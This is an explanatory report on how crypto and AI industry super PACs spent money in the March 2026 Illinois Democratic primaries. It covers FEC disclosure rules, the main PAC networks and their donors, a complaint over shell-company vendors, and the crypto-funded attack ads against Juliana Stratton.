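# AI and Crypto Super PAC Spending in the March 2026 Illinois Democratic Primaries

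## The March 2026 primaries and the rules for super PACs

On 17 March 2026, Illinois Democrats chose their nominees for an open US Senate seat and several open House seats. The cryptocurrency and artificial intelligence industries spent heavily on those primaries through super PACs, political committees that may raise and spend unlimited money as long as they stay independent of the candidates. *AI and Crypto spent nearly $20 million to reshape Illinois's Democratic primaries* (Brown, 2026), an Associated Press report, puts the two industries' total at almost $20 million. Most of that spending failed to achieve its aim. Lieutenant Governor Juliana Stratton, whom the crypto committees attacked hardest, won the Senate nomination, and the Associated Press called the results an early setback for technology firms trying to reshape the midterm elections.

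Separate tallies add up to somewhat less. White, in *90% of crypto's Illinois primary spending failed to achieve its objective*, counted $14.2 million from the crypto committees. IPM Newsroom's *Super PAC scorecard* put spending by the AI group Think Big at $2.5 million going into the last week. A rival AI group, Jobs and Democracy PAC, may have added about $1 million, though accounts disagree on whether it went ahead with its campaign. A fair range for the two industries' combined spending is therefore $17 million to $20 million. That is around a fifth of the $92 million that The American Prospect (2026) estimated all sides spent on the Senate race and four House races.

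### Open seats in a safe state

Dick Durbin was giving up his Senate seat after 30 years. Raja Krishnamoorthi of the 8th District and Robin Kelly of the 2nd ran to replace him, which left their House seats open. Danny Davis of the 7th, who had been in the House since 1997, and Jan Schakowsky of the 9th, who had been there since 1999, also retired.

The Democratic primary was the real contest for all five seats. *Super PACs Swarm Illinois Democratic Primary* (Bloomberg Government, 2026) described the winners as shoo-ins in November, and *AIPAC Splits in Illinois Races After $20M in Spending* (Shaw, 2026) treated the four House districts as safe for Democrats. An industry that wanted to elect a friendlier member of Congress from Chicago, or keep out an unfriendly one, therefore had to spend before the 17 March primary.

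Austin Weekly News (2026) counted 14 candidates in the 7th District, and Heartland Signal (2026) counted ten in the 2nd. Unlike Texas and North Carolina, Illinois holds no runoff, so the candidate with the most votes wins the nomination, even without a majority. Election-night figures in The American Prospect show that a small share of the vote could be enough to win.

| District | Outgoing member | Why the seat was open | Winner | Nearest rival |
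|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2nd | Robin Kelly | Ran for Senate | Donna Miller, just over 40% | Jesse Jackson Jr., 29% |
| 7th | Danny Davis | Retired | La Shawn Ford, about 24% | Melissa Conyears-Ervin, 20.5% |
| 8th | Raja Krishnamoorthi | Ran for Senate | Melissa Bean, 31.8% | Junaid Ahmed, about five points behind |
| 9th | Jan Schakowsky | Retired | Daniel Biss, 29.5% | Kat Abughazaleh, 26% |

Ford won with about a quarter of the vote, some 3.5 points ahead of Conyears-Ervin. In a primary with 100,000 votes, that lead would be 3,500 votes. Advertising that moves a few thousand voters can decide races this close, which is much of why they attract outside spending. But attack ads are less effective in a crowded field, because a voter who turns against one candidate has a dozen others to choose from and may well not pick the one the advertiser prefers.

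Candidates had filed their petitions by 3 November 2025, according to The Green Papers' *Illinois 2026 General Election*, so the super PACs knew who was running months before the primaries. Chambana Today gave 5 February as the start of early voting. An ad released in mid-February therefore reached people who could vote the same day.

### What a super PAC may and may not do

An ordinary political action committee, or PAC, can accept at most $5,000 a year from one person and give a candidate at most $5,000 per election. A super PAC can raise unlimited money from people and companies and spend without limit, but it may not give money to candidates or coordinate its spending with them or their campaigns. Federal law calls uncoordinated spending for or against a named candidate an independent expenditure.

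This arrangement rests on two court rulings from 2010. In *Citizens United v. FEC*, the Supreme Court struck down limits on independent spending by corporations and unions. The majority reasoned that the government may restrict political money to prevent corruption, and that spending no candidate has arranged does not cause the kind of corruption that justifies limits. Two months later, in *SpeechNow.org v. FEC*, a federal appeals court in Washington struck down limits on donations to groups that only spend independently. The judges held that if such spending cannot corrupt, neither can the donations that fund it. That July the Federal Election Commission (FEC), which administers campaign finance law, accepted that these groups could also take unlimited corporate money.

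In a part of *Citizens United* that gets less attention, the justices also held by 8 to 1 that the government may require political spenders to disclose their donors (Petry, 2026, *Money in Politics Roundup*). The rules for super PACs depend on disclosure and on the ban on coordination with campaigns, and both are weaker than they look. Petry describes super PACs that increasingly resemble arms of a campaign. In the 2026 Texas Senate primary, for example, two Democratic candidates reportedly posted strategies on their websites, where friendly super PACs could read them.

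The FEC also lacked the quorum it needed to enforce the law during the primaries. It has six seats and needs four members for a quorum. The *Notice of Lack of Quorum* (2026), which the agency filed in a federal court three weeks after the Illinois vote, traces the shortage to a departure on 30 April 2025. Garrett (2025), of the Congressional Research Service, explains that without a quorum the commission cannot hold hearings, issue rules or enforce the law, although the law stays in force and the Justice Department can still bring criminal cases. The FEC therefore could not have enforced the law in response to a complaint about illegal coordination in Illinois. Its remaining staff kept the agency running, so committees still filed reports and the public could still read them. On 2 December 2026 the commission still had no quorum after 19 months, its longest such stretch in half a century,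 according to New York Times reporting quoted in Political Wire's *Federal Campaign Watchdog Hobbled as 2028 Race Looms* (2026).

### Fast reports on spending, slow reports on donors

Super PACs must report what they spend quickly. The FEC's *Independent expenditures* page sets out two regimes, which differ by how near the election is:

- Up to the 20th day before an election, a committee that spends $10,000 or more on a race must report within 48 hours of the ad's appearance.
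- After that, the threshold falls to $1,000 and the deadline to 24 hours. This period stops a day before the election.

The FEC adds together what a committee spends supporting one candidate and attacking an opponent, so the committee cannot stay under the reporting threshold by splitting its money between the two. For Illinois, the 24-hour reporting period ran from 26 February to 15 March, according to the FEC's *24- and 48-Hour Reports of Independent Expenditures periods*. Each report must name the candidate and, under the Code of Federal Regulations (2023), state whether the money is for or against that candidate.

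None of these reports covers donors. Donors appear in a committee's regular financial reports, which are due less often and which the committee can choose to file quarterly or monthly. A committee that files quarterly must also file a report before a primary. The FEC's *Congressional pre-election reporting dates (2026)* lists 5 March as the Illinois deadline for that report, which covers money received up to 25 February. A committee that files monthly does not have to file a pre-primary report, and its February report was due on 20 March, three days after the vote. A new committee that received its first money in February and filed monthly could therefore run ads for weeks without disclosing any donors before the vote.

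Two committees in Illinois, Elect Chicago Women and Affordable Chicago Now, hid their donors in this way. Neither had links to AI or crypto. The Chicago radio station WBEZ reported that they appeared in January, with websites that did not mention Israel, and were soon running millions of dollars in ads for Miller, Bean and a state senator, Laura Fine. Many people suspected that the American Israel Public Affairs Committee (AIPAC), a pro-Israel lobby, was funding them. Jewish Insider (2026) wrote in February that the donors would be disclosed close to Election Day. By 27 February, an Associated Press story carried by PBS News, *AIPAC faces test of its power in Illinois primary* (2026), said the disclosure would come after the primary, which fits a monthly filing schedule. Later filings confirmed the suspicion about AIPAC, which Petry reports moved more than $5 million into the two groups shortly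 before the vote. Brendan Glavin of OpenSecrets, a nonprofit that tracks political money, told Michigan Public (2026) that the technique is not uncommon among national super PACs.

The reporting gap can matter even when a committee is established and open about whom it supports. Illinois Future PAC (2026), which backed Stratton with Governor JB Pritzker's money, reported in mid-April that it had received $5,508,500 between 26 February and 31 March. That was 86 percent of what it had raised since New Year, and all of it arrived after the cut-off for the pre-primary report. Voters knew that Pritzker supported Stratton, but they learned only in April that the support had come to more than $10 million, according to a Chicago Tribune story in the Miami Herald (2026). In the final weeks before an election, a candidate's own campaign must report any contribution of $1,000 or more within 48 hours,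 but this rule does not apply to super PACs.

Fairshake, the main crypto group, had much less to hide about its funding, since it had been active in the 2024 elections and its backers were well known. Brown found that the crypto and AI groups' television ads and fliers only occasionally alluded to crypto or AI, and focused instead on fighting President Trump and defending liberal policies. Disclosure rules don't require ads to mention the issues that motivate their funders. A viewer who wanted to know why a committee cared about a House race in Chicago had to find the committee's name in the small print and look up its funders.

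### One filing, line by line

Think Big handles Democratic races for Leading the Future, a super PAC network funded by AI investors and executives. Think Big's *24/48 Hour Report of Independent Expenditures* (2026), filed with the FEC on 14 February, covers its first purchases in Illinois.

The form has four Illinois entries of $555,568.06 each, two for Jackson in the 2nd District and two for Bean in the 8th. Each candidate has one entry dated 13 February and one dated 16 February, totaling $1,111,136.12 per candidate. The payee for all four is Lantern Production Consultants LLC of Sparks, Nevada, and the listed purpose is "Digital Advertising / Production". Three smaller entries concern Alex Bores, a House candidate in New York, and bring the form's total to $2,419,888.97.

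The form gives a running total for the year in each race. For Jackson and for Bean, that total equals the sum of the two new entries, so Think Big had spent nothing on either race in 2026 before this purchase. In the New York race, the running total was already about $1 million higher than the new entries. The amounts for Jackson and Bean are the same, which suggests that someone split one Illinois budget equally, without much regard for how the two districts differed. IPM Newsroom later reported $1.4 million for Jackson and $1.1 million for Bean, which would mean that nearly all of Think Big's spending for Bean was in this one filing, while Jackson got roughly $300,000 more.

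The odd cents may come from an agency that keeps 10 percent of every invoice. Subtracting 10 percent from two of the New York entries, $11,111.11 and $113,611.11, leaves $10,000 and $102,250 to the nearest cent. Subtracting it from each Illinois entry leaves $500,011.25, which would be the cost of the ads. This is only a guess from arithmetic, because the form does not separate a vendor's fee from the cost of the ads.

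The form does not include a script, the websites or apps that carried the ads, or the number of people who saw them. It also omits Lantern's suppliers, Think Big's donors, and any reason why an AI group would want Jackson or Bean in Congress. Think Big's regular reports list its donors, and where the money came from another committee, that committee's reports list its own donors. The only information on coordination is a declaration, under penalty of perjury, that Think Big did not consult or cooperate with any candidate.

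### What Illinois had already regulated

Illinois had given both industries some cause for concern the summer before. On 18 August 2025 Pritzker signed the *Digital Assets and Consumer Protection Act*, which puts crypto businesses under the state's Department of Financial and Professional Regulation. A company that exchanges, transfers or stores digital assets for Illinois residents must register with the department, hold capital, and either post a bond or keep a trust account for customers' claims. It also needs written programs against fraud, money laundering and cyberattacks.

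The rules on customers' assets are the strictest part. A firm has to keep enough of each asset to pay everyone who is owed it, separate from its own property, and it may not lend those assets out or pledge them. If the firm goes bankrupt, its creditors have no claim on the customers' assets. These rules followed a wave of crypto bankruptcies in 2022 that left many customers without their savings, according to IDFPR's fact sheet, *Digital Assets and Consumer Protection Act ("DACPA")* (2025). Before an exchange lists a new asset, it must also certify that it has assessed the risks and disclosed its conflicts of interest, unless New York had already approved the asset. The Act does not cover people who only write software, trade directly with one another or help run a blockchain network.

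On the same day, Pritzker signed a companion law on crypto kiosks, the machines that sell digital assets for cash. The law caps fees at 18 percent and limits new customers to $2,500 a day. Pritzker said in IDFPR's *Gov. Pritzker Signs Historic Legislation to Protect Consumers from Cryptocurrency Scams* (2025) that the Trump administration was "letting crypto bros write federal policy".

The Illinois General Assembly's page for the crypto bill, *SB1797* (2025), lists State Senator Robert Peters among the sponsors. Fairshake spent money to defeat Peters in the 2nd District primary. The law applies only where federal law does not override it, and companies have until 1 July 2027 to meet its central requirement, registration. In March 2026, Congress could still override parts of the law before that deadline, which gave the industry a practical reason to care who represented Illinois in Washington.

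The AI law was much narrower. The Wellness and Oversight for Psychological Resources Act, which Pritzker signed on 1 August 2025, bars anyone from using AI to provide therapy or make therapeutic decisions. Licensed professionals may still use it for administrative work and other support (IDFPR, *Gov Pritzker Signs Legislation Prohibiting AI Therapy in Illinois*, 2025). *New Illinois Law Restricts Use of AI in Mental Health Therapy* (Silverboard and Santana, 2025) reports that the Act passed almost unanimously, partly in response to news stories about chatbots that gave people harmful advice, and took effect immediately. Engadget's *Illinois is the first state to ban AI therapists* overstated the novelty, since Nevada had acted a little earlier. The Act puts no duties on the companies that train the most capable models, but bills that would do so were before the legislature in the spring of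 2026.

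## The AI and crypto groups that spent, and what they wanted

Three super PAC networks spent most of the crypto and AI money in the Illinois congressional primaries. Fairshake spends for the crypto industry, Leading the Future for light regulation of AI, and Public First for stricter AI rules. Each network has a lead committee, an arm for Democratic races and an arm for Republican ones. Each also has ties to a 501(c)(4), a type of nonprofit that may do some political work without having to name its donors. Meta, the owner of Facebook, funded a separate committee, Making Our Tomorrow, which spent in state House primaries.

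The names in this table come from three Citation Needed profiles on the writer Molly White's tracker: *FairShake*, *Leading the Future* and *Public First*.

| Network | Started | Democratic arm | Republican arm | Linked nonprofit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fairshake | Late 2023 | Protect Progress | Defend American Jobs | Cedar Innovation Foundation (denies a formal link) |
| Leading the Future | August 2025 | Think Big | American Mission | Build American AI |
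| Public First | Late 2025 | Jobs and Democracy PAC | Defending Our Values | Public First Action |

### Fairshake's money and aims

Fairshake had far more to spend than either AI network. White's *Crypto super PACs have hundreds of millions ready to spend on the midterms* (2026) reports that Fairshake had $64 million left from the 2024 elections and then raised another $129 million. The total matches the $193 million in cash that Axios' *Leading crypto PAC has already raised $193M for 2026* (2026) reported in late January.

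Three companies gave nearly all the new money. White lists $56 million from Coinbase, the largest American crypto exchange, $48 million from the payments company Ripple and $24 million from the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz, also known as a16z. The Citation Needed profile puts Coinbase's total at $64.3 million, and an $8.1 million gift dated October 2025 would account for the difference. On 20 December 2024, about six weeks after the 2024 election, Coinbase gave Fairshake 236 bitcoin, then worth $23 million.

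Protect Progress raised only $350,000 of its own but spent $30.2 million over the whole 2026 cycle. Its donors are, in practice, Fairshake's donors.

Fairshake says it supports candidates who want the United States to be home to the builders of "the next generation of the internet", as quoted in FactCheck.org's *Fairshake* (2024). By early 2026, Congress had passed a law on stablecoins, which are digital tokens meant to hold a steady value, usually one dollar. The crypto industry now wanted a "market structure" bill to settle whether the Securities and Exchange Commission or the Commodity Futures Trading Commission regulates digital assets.

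That bill was in trouble in the Senate. Axios reported that Coinbase had withdrawn its support from one version, that banks wanted to stop other companies from paying rewards on stablecoins, and that Democrats wanted ethics rules for senior officials because of the Trump family's crypto business. If the dispute lasted into 2027, whoever won Durbin's seat would vote on the bill.

### The 2024 method and the Katie Porter race

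Fairshake developed its method in the 2024 elections. *AI Tried to Buy the Midterms* (Sledge, 2026) describes the method as building a very large fund, using it to punish candidates who oppose the industry's preferred rules, and spending on allies or possible allies in both parties.

Within about a week in the late spring of 2024, Ripple, Andreessen Horowitz and Coinbase each gave Fairshake $25 million, which brought its total to $161 million, according to Fortune (2024). A fund that size can influence politicians Fairshake never spends money on, if they know the money is there and have seen a colleague lose. Axios' *How Fairshake has shaken out so far* (2024) said at the time that elected officials might hesitate to attack the industry if it showed it could hurt people at the polls.

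The colleague who lost was Katie Porter, a Democratic congresswoman who ran for the Senate in California. Fairshake spent $10,044,813 against her in the March 2024 primary, according to Follow the Crypto's *California*. That was about a quarter of the lead committee's independent expenditures for 2023 and 2024, which totaled $40.7 million according to the FEC.

Porter had not said much about crypto. FactCheck.org noted that Fairshake reportedly saw her as a future ally of Massachusetts Senator Elizabeth Warren, the industry's best-known critic in Congress. White told the Washington Examiner that Warren's endorsement of Porter "seemed enough to bring down the full weight of the crypto PACs". In the Washington Examiner's *Crypto cash floods Illinois Senate race as super PACs escalate attacks*, she compared Porter to Juliana Stratton, another Senate candidate with Warren's endorsement and little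 record on crypto.

Porter finished third, far behind the two candidates who advanced to the general election, and she might have lost even without Fairshake's spending against her. But other politicians could not know that, and they had good reason to assume the spending had defeated her.

Fairshake spent even more on helping candidates. White reports $40 million in crypto support for Bernie Moreno, the Republican who beat Senator Sherrod Brown in Ohio, and more than $10 million for Elissa Slotkin, the Democrat who won Michigan's open Senate seat. Fairshake largely stayed out of Massachusetts, where John Deaton, a pro-crypto Republican, challenged Warren and lost by nearly 20 points. White thinks the group judged that race unwinnable and wanted to protect its image as a winner.

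### How good was the 2024 record?

After the 2024 elections, Fairshake was reputed to have won 91 percent of its races and never lost a primary, but the claim about primaries looks doubtful. In June 2024, when most of the contests already decided were primaries, Axios cited a CNBC count in which Fairshake had won 33 of 35 races. If either of the other two was a decided primary, Fairshake had lost at least one. CoinDesk, a crypto news site, counted only 20 wins at about the same time, so the tally also depends on what counts as a Fairshake race.

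The 91 percent figure is plausible as a count, since 33 of 35 is 94 percent, but it measures influence poorly because it gives every race the same weight. Follow the Crypto lists $108,545 from Protect Progress for Ro Khanna, who held a safe Democratic seat in California. In a win rate, that counts as much as the $40 million spent in Ohio. The same page lists about $1 million for Mike Garcia, a California Republican who lost a competitive seat.

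The crypto industry spent about $60 million of its roughly $130 million on the Senate contests in Ohio, Michigan and California, and Fairshake got the result it wanted in all three. Semafor's *Did crypto get unlikely help becoming a campaign kingmaker?* found that AIPAC had also put money into all 29 races that the main Fairshake committee targeted, spending $32.09 million compared with Fairshake's $40.66 million. Some people in the industry privately wondered whether Fairshake had built its reputation by following AIPAC. Because AIPAC also spent heavily in these races and many of the candidates were likely to win anyway, Fairshake's win rate mostly shows that it chose its races well.

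### Leading the Future and Think Big

Leading the Future registered with the FEC on 15 August 2025, and Think Big followed on 15 October. Both dates come from a complaint by Campaign Legal Center (2026), a nonprofit that presses for stricter enforcement of campaign finance law.

Two pairs of donors provided nearly all of the network's money. Marc Andreessen and Ben Horowitz, the founders of Andreessen Horowitz, gave $12.5 million each in August 2025. Greg Brockman, the president of OpenAI, and his wife Anna gave $12.5 million each in September. Andreessen and Horowitz each gave another $12.5 million on 11 February 2026, five weeks before the Illinois vote. The AI search company Perplexity added $100,000. These contributions total $75.1 million, two-thirds of it from Andreessen and Horowitz. By the spring, Leading the Future had given $10 million of this to Think Big, which also received $500,000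 directly from the investor Ron Conway.

Leading the Future told NOTUS (2026) that it had raised $125 million in 2025 and entered 2026 with $70 million in cash. Its FEC filings show $50.8 million raised and $49.6 million in cash, as Bloomberg Government's *Andreessen, Horowitz Fuel AI Industry's $51 Million Midterm Haul* (2026) reported. The figures differ partly because the group's own totals include nonprofits, which do not file with the FEC. The group may also have counted pledges, since The American Prospect described the $125 million as commitments.

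Campaign Legal Center also gives a total of more than $125 million, but it seems to have counted $50 million twice. Its complaint lists $25 million each from Andreessen and Horowitz and another $50 million from their firm, which looks like the same money. Without the duplicate, its list also comes to $75.1 million. Going by the filings, the super PACs had at most about $75 million available for the first months of 2026, including the February gifts, which was well under half of what Fairshake had.

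### Public First and Jobs and Democracy PAC

Two former members of Congress launched Public First Action in late 2025 to counter Leading the Future, according to a Reuters report (Rozen, 2026). Brad Carson, an Oklahoma Democrat, leads Jobs and Democracy PAC, and Chris Stewart, a Utah Republican, leads Defending Our Values.

This network kept most of its money in the nonprofit. Its super PACs held little, though Carson said in February that his group had raised nearly $50 million. Axios' *AI influence network takes shape as cash piles up* (2026) reported that Jobs and Democracy PAC had about $1 million left at the end of March, two weeks after the Illinois vote. By then the PAC had spent about $1.6 million on Representative Valerie Foushee in North Carolina and nearly $470,000 on Alex Bores in New York.

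The nonprofit sent the super PACs money when they needed it. The Citation Needed profile lists about $5.5 million in transfers before the Illinois vote, all but $50,000 of it sent between 17 and 24 February.

### Did Anthropic fund Jobs and Democracy PAC?

News reports often call Jobs and Democracy PAC "Anthropic-funded" or "Anthropic-backed". Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, gave $20 million to Public First Action on 12 February 2026, but says that none of the money could go to elections.

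Nobody outside seems to have known this at the time. Anthropic (2026) wrote in its announcement that the nonprofit would support public education and promote safeguards, but did not mention a restriction. Reuters reported that the company would spend $20 million "to back U.S. political candidates". Bloomberg Government likewise titled its story *Anthropic Pledges $20 Million to Candidates Who Favor AI Safety* (2026).

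The restriction on Anthropic's gift became public in April, a month after the Illinois vote. Transformer, a publication about AI policy, had asked the company whether the gift broke the law that bars federal contractors from making political contributions. A spokesperson replied that Anthropic had "restricted its donation from being used to influence federal elections", according to Transformer's *Anthropic's donations can't be used to influence elections*. When it gave a second $20 million in July, Anthropic (2026) said that neither gift could be used to influence the election of any candidate for federal, state or local office.

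If Public First Action kept to those terms, other donors' money paid for all of the PAC's ads, and Anthropic's corporate money paid for none. Transformer's *AI safety PACs should be more transparent about who's funding them* calculated that at least $5.5 million of what the nonprofit had passed to its super PACs came from other donors, whom the nonprofit has not named.

The gift could still have helped the PAC indirectly. If Anthropic paid for the nonprofit's staff, polling and issue ads, donors who set no restrictions could fund election spending instead. A 501(c)(4) also may not make electoral politics its primary activity, which lawyers usually take to mean that less than half of its spending can go to elections. A group that spends $20 million of restricted money on public education can therefore spend almost $20 million of unrestricted money on elections. For two months, politicians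 also believed that a very rich company was ready to pay for campaigns on this side, which in Transformer's view made Public First look like a more credible opponent.

Anthropic's employees can give to super PACs as individuals. Jobs and Democracy PAC had raised $20.74 million by the end of September, about 94 percent of it from Public First Action and the Public First super PAC, according to Transformer's *Jobs and Democracy PAC* (2026). Jan Leike, who leads alignment research at Anthropic, gave the PAC $100,000 directly. Anthropic staff also gave about $3.2 million to the wider network, including $1 million from the chief executive, Dario Amodei, but his gift is dated 4 May, after the Illinois primaries. In an article reposted by Rep. Ted Lieu's office (2026), Carson said that employees of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and X had also given to the nonprofit.

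The PAC is linked to a nonprofit that Anthropic funds, but calling it "Anthropic-funded" is wrong, at least as a statement about company money in March. Calling Leading the Future "OpenAI's super PAC" is also misleading, because the Brockmans gave as private individuals and OpenAI says it is staying out of the midterms.

Transformer also noted the irony that Public First campaigns for AI companies to be more transparent yet hides more of its election donors than Leading the Future does. Michael Cohen, an AI researcher at Berkeley who gave $500,000 openly, told Transformer that using a nonprofit this way "seems pretty standard".

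### What the two AI networks disagree about

Leading the Future argues for one national set of AI rules. Its leaders, Zac Moffatt and Josh Vlasto, told The American Prospect that lawmakers have a responsibility to enact "a national regulatory framework" that keeps the United States ahead in AI, wins the race against China and protects children and other users. The practical argument is that developers release the same model in every state, and complying with fifty sets of rules would cost more than complying with one. If the strictest state effectively set the rules for everyone, voters elsewhere would have had no say in them.

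Public First's side starts from the fact that Congress has not passed such a framework. When it announced its gift in February, Anthropic wrote that there was none "on the horizon" while AI was improving quickly. It listed the policies that it and Public First Action support:

- rules that make developers of the most powerful models show how they manage risks
- a federal framework, with state laws left in place unless Congress enacts stronger safeguards
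- export controls on AI chips
- targeted rules against AI-enabled biological weapons and cyberattacks

Both networks say they want federal rules, but they disagree about what should happen to state laws if those rules are weak or never come. In June 2025, members of Congress tried to ban states from regulating AI for ten years without setting a comparable federal standard. The final law omitted the ban, but The American Prospect reported that it was still a priority for many pro-AI politicians and donors. This is why Public First accuses Leading the Future of fighting regulation outright while claiming to want a federal standard. Leading the Future could best answer that charge by backing a bill with serious federal requirements.

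Critics accuse Anthropic of self-interest as well. White argues in *I'm launching Tech Influence Watch as AI follows crypto into politics* that such safety efforts often serve to disadvantage competitors. Anthropic replies that the rules it supports would increase scrutiny of companies like itself and spare smaller developers. Both points can be true, because a company that already tests its models and publishes the results loses little from a law that makes its rivals do the same.

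The networks were already spending against each other in a New York congressional race before Illinois voted. By 19 February, Leading the Future's side had spent $1.1 million against Bores, who had co-written an AI law in New York, and Jobs and Democracy PAC was spending $450,000 to support him, according to Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic-Backed Group Jumps Into New York Congressional Race* (2026).

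### What the crypto and AI networks share

Leading the Future has much closer ties to Fairshake than to its AI rival. Andreessen Horowitz and its founders put $24 million into Fairshake and $50 million into Leading the Future before the Illinois vote. Vlasto, Fairshake's spokesman, helps run Leading the Future and is Think Big's treasurer. White also names Chris Lehane, a Coinbase board member who helped set up Fairshake, became an OpenAI executive and is one of the people behind Leading the Future.

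This helps explain why the two networks use such similar methods, and White suspects that they coordinate. By late spring 2026 she had found seven races in which both networks' Republican arms spent money, and they backed the same candidate in all seven. In Illinois' 2nd District, Think Big supported Jesse Jackson Jr. while Fairshake attacked his opponent Robert Peters. Working together in this way would not break the ban on coordination, because super PACs may plan with one another.

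Fairshake and Leading the Future share one very large donor and a few strategists. However, Coinbase and Ripple, Fairshake's two largest donors, are not among Leading the Future's main funders, and the Brockmans are not among Fairshake's. The overlap makes a shared plan possible but does not prove one in any particular race.

### The complaint about Think Big's payments

Think Big's February filing named Lantern Production Consultants as the payee for its Illinois ads. On 5 May 2026, Campaign Legal Center filed an FEC complaint alleging that Lantern is a shell company that hides who really did the work.

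By the end of April, Think Big had reported spending $6.7 million, 96.8 percent of it with Lantern. American Mission, its Republican counterpart, had paid 94.4 percent of its $4.4 million to another company, Summit Ridge Media Group. Both companies were registered in Delaware on 30 October 2025, use mailbox services in Nevada as their addresses, and have no website. Campaign Legal Center found no client for Lantern except Think Big, and none for Summit Ridge outside the Leading the Future network. Yet Think Big reported buying polling, research, television ads, direct mail, text messages and several kinds of consulting from Lantern, services that usually come from different specialists.

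Using a middleman is not illegal in itself. A committee must name everyone it pays more than $200 in a year, but in 1983 the FEC told Walter Mondale's presidential campaign that it did not have to list the companies its media vendor hired. The FEC based this on the vendor being separate from the campaign, negotiating at arm's length and expecting to have other clients. Campaign Legal Center argues that Lantern meets none of these conditions.

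It also cites cases in which the FEC acted. In one, the Senate candidate Woody Jenkins admitted that he had paid a phone-bank company through his media vendor to hide his campaign's link to it from the public. The company had ties to the white supremacist David Duke. The evidence in the Jenkins case was stronger because the FEC knew who the hidden payee was. Campaign Legal Center has not identified anyone whom Lantern paid, so its case rests on the companies' timing, addresses and lack of other clients. These facts are a good reason to investigate but do not establish a violation.

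The motive is also uncertain. Campaign Legal Center's *Ending the Shell Game That Conceals Millions in Election Campaign Spending* suggests that consultants may have wanted to avoid publicity for working against AI regulation, or may have feared trouble with their own party for joining an effort that helps both parties. Illinois voters could see that Think Big paid for the ads but could not find out who made them. The names could also matter to enforcement, because a super PAC and a candidate could coordinate illegally through a consultant who works for both.

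The super PACs say they follow the law (Birnbaum, 2026, *AI Super PACs Are Improperly Hiding Payments, FEC Complaint Says*). An earlier case gives them some support. In 2022 three FEC commissioners voted to dismiss a similar complaint against MAGA PAC, partly because they thought a committee must name the final payee only when the company it paid is a mere conduit. Campaign Legal Center was still challenging that dismissal in court when it filed the new complaint. Without a quorum, the FEC could not open an investigation or rule on the complaint before the November election.

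## Crypto spending against Juliana Stratton in the Senate race

Crypto committees spent about $10.5 million on the Senate primary, far more than on any other Illinois contest, and nearly all of it paid for attacks on Juliana Stratton. She still won, with 40.4 percent of the vote. The American Prospect reported on voting day that AIPAC had put no direct money into the race, although its affiliates had spent millions on the House primaries around Chicago. Crypto money is therefore easiest to examine on its own in the Senate race.

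### Three candidates and a long head start

Ten Democrats were on the ballot, but only three had a real chance. Stratton, the lieutenant governor since 2019, entered the race the day after Durbin announced his retirement in April 2025, and Governor JB Pritzker endorsed her immediately. She refused corporate PAC money and wanted to abolish Immigration and Customs Enforcement (ICE), the federal agency that arrests and deports immigrants. Raja Krishnamoorthi, a congressman from the northwestern suburbs, ran anti-ICE ads about his own life as an immigrant. The Congressional Black Caucus endorsed Robin Kelly, a congresswoman from the south suburbs who ran to the left of the other two on Gaza.

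Krishnamoorthi had by far the most money. By the end of March his campaign had raised $31.4 million, compared with $4.8 million for Stratton's and $3.5 million for Kelly's. Moore, in *Krishnamoorthi spends $450K per week on TV ads in Senate race*, described both women as struggling to keep pace. For the first eight months, Krishnamoorthi was almost the only candidate advertising on television and online, according to Moore (2026) in *Stratton’s Jesse Jackson endorsement claim creates last-minute campaign turmoil*.

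The polls reflected that advantage at first. In early January an Emerson College poll had him 21 points ahead of Stratton, with almost half of voters undecided. He led among men and voters over 50, and Stratton did better with women and younger voters, according to Legis1, a political data site.

| Poll or result | Krishnamoorthi | Stratton | Kelly |
|---|---|---|---|
| Emerson College, 3–5 January | 31% | 10% | 8% |
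| Public Policy Polling, 2–3 February | 34% | 23% | 8% |
| Public Policy Polling, 23–24 February | 29% | 27% | 13% |
| Public Policy Polling, 2–3 March | 30% | 33% | 11% |
| Public Policy Polling, 9–10 March | 30% | 32% | 13% |
| Victory Research, 13–15 March | 32% | 29% | 14% |
| Result, 17 March | 32.7% | 40.4% | 18.3% |

Public Policy Polling is a Democratic firm, and two other Democratic firms still had Krishnamoorthi ahead by ten points or more in the first week of March. No single poll deserves much trust, but every firm that polled repeatedly over the winter found Stratton gaining, and none found Krishnamoorthi gaining much. He finished less than two points above his January polling number, after his campaign spent $28 million.

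### What Fairshake bought, and when

Fairshake's first online ads in the race appeared on 26 February, three weeks after early voting began, according to Follow the Crypto's *Illinois Senate election*. The site lists 21 ads that Fairshake ran through Google before the vote. Their price ranges add up to a total of $25,000 to $32,000, for four to six million views. The site's editors track these ads mostly by hand and may have missed some, but online advertising was clearly a small part of the effort, and most of the money went to television.

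The television campaign grew quickly:

- By 4 March, Fairshake had reserved more than $7 million of airtime against Stratton, her campaign said in Axios' *Crypto industry quietly powers negative campaign ads in Illinois*. Her spokesperson called it Fairshake's largest investment in any race in the country.
- By 10 March, the crypto committees had spent more than $5.5 million on ads attacking her, as Szalinski and Moore (2026), in *Outside groups spending big on Illinois Senate race*, reported.
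- AdImpact, a firm that tracks political advertising, estimated that Fairshake's reservations could take its total to about $8.2 million, according to the Washington Examiner.
- The final figure was $10,000,409, in Legis1's summary of FEC filings up to 31 July.

The reserved figure for 4 March is higher than the spent figure for 10 March because a reservation covers ads that have not run yet. If the 10 March count was roughly complete, Fairshake spent more than $4 million in the last week. Chicago stations such as Fox 32 and ABC 7 sometimes ran several of its ads in a single commercial break. By Citation Needed's count, the spending against Stratton was still the Fairshake network's fifth-largest for or against any candidate in the 2026 cycle as of December.

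### Ads about Madigan and an ICE contractor

Fairshake made two accusations in its television ads, one of which was that Stratton was an ally of Michael Madigan, the former speaker of the Illinois House, whom a federal jury had convicted of bribery and other crimes. Madigan's name is synonymous with corruption in Illinois, so the accusation needed little explanation.

The other charge was that the Democratic Lieutenant Governors Association, a group that supported Stratton, had taken money from an ICE contractor. Stratton had been criticizing Krishnamoorthi for a donation from the head of a company with an ICE contract, and Fairshake's ad suggested that she was no better. However, the contractor's money had gone to an outside group rather than to the candidate, as Krishnamoorthi's donation had.

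Neither charge concerns digital assets. Molly White told the Washington Examiner that none of the ads she had seen so far "mentioned or even alluded to crypto", and Axios reported the same about Fairshake's Illinois ads. DL News' *Crypto loses Illinois Senate vote but Fairshake Super PAC vows to fight* described the ads as framing Stratton as hostile to digital assets and innovation, but that is probably Fairshake's reason for running the ads rather than their content. White's and Axios' accounts of the content match the reporting from Capitol News Illinois, a nonprofit news service that covers state government.

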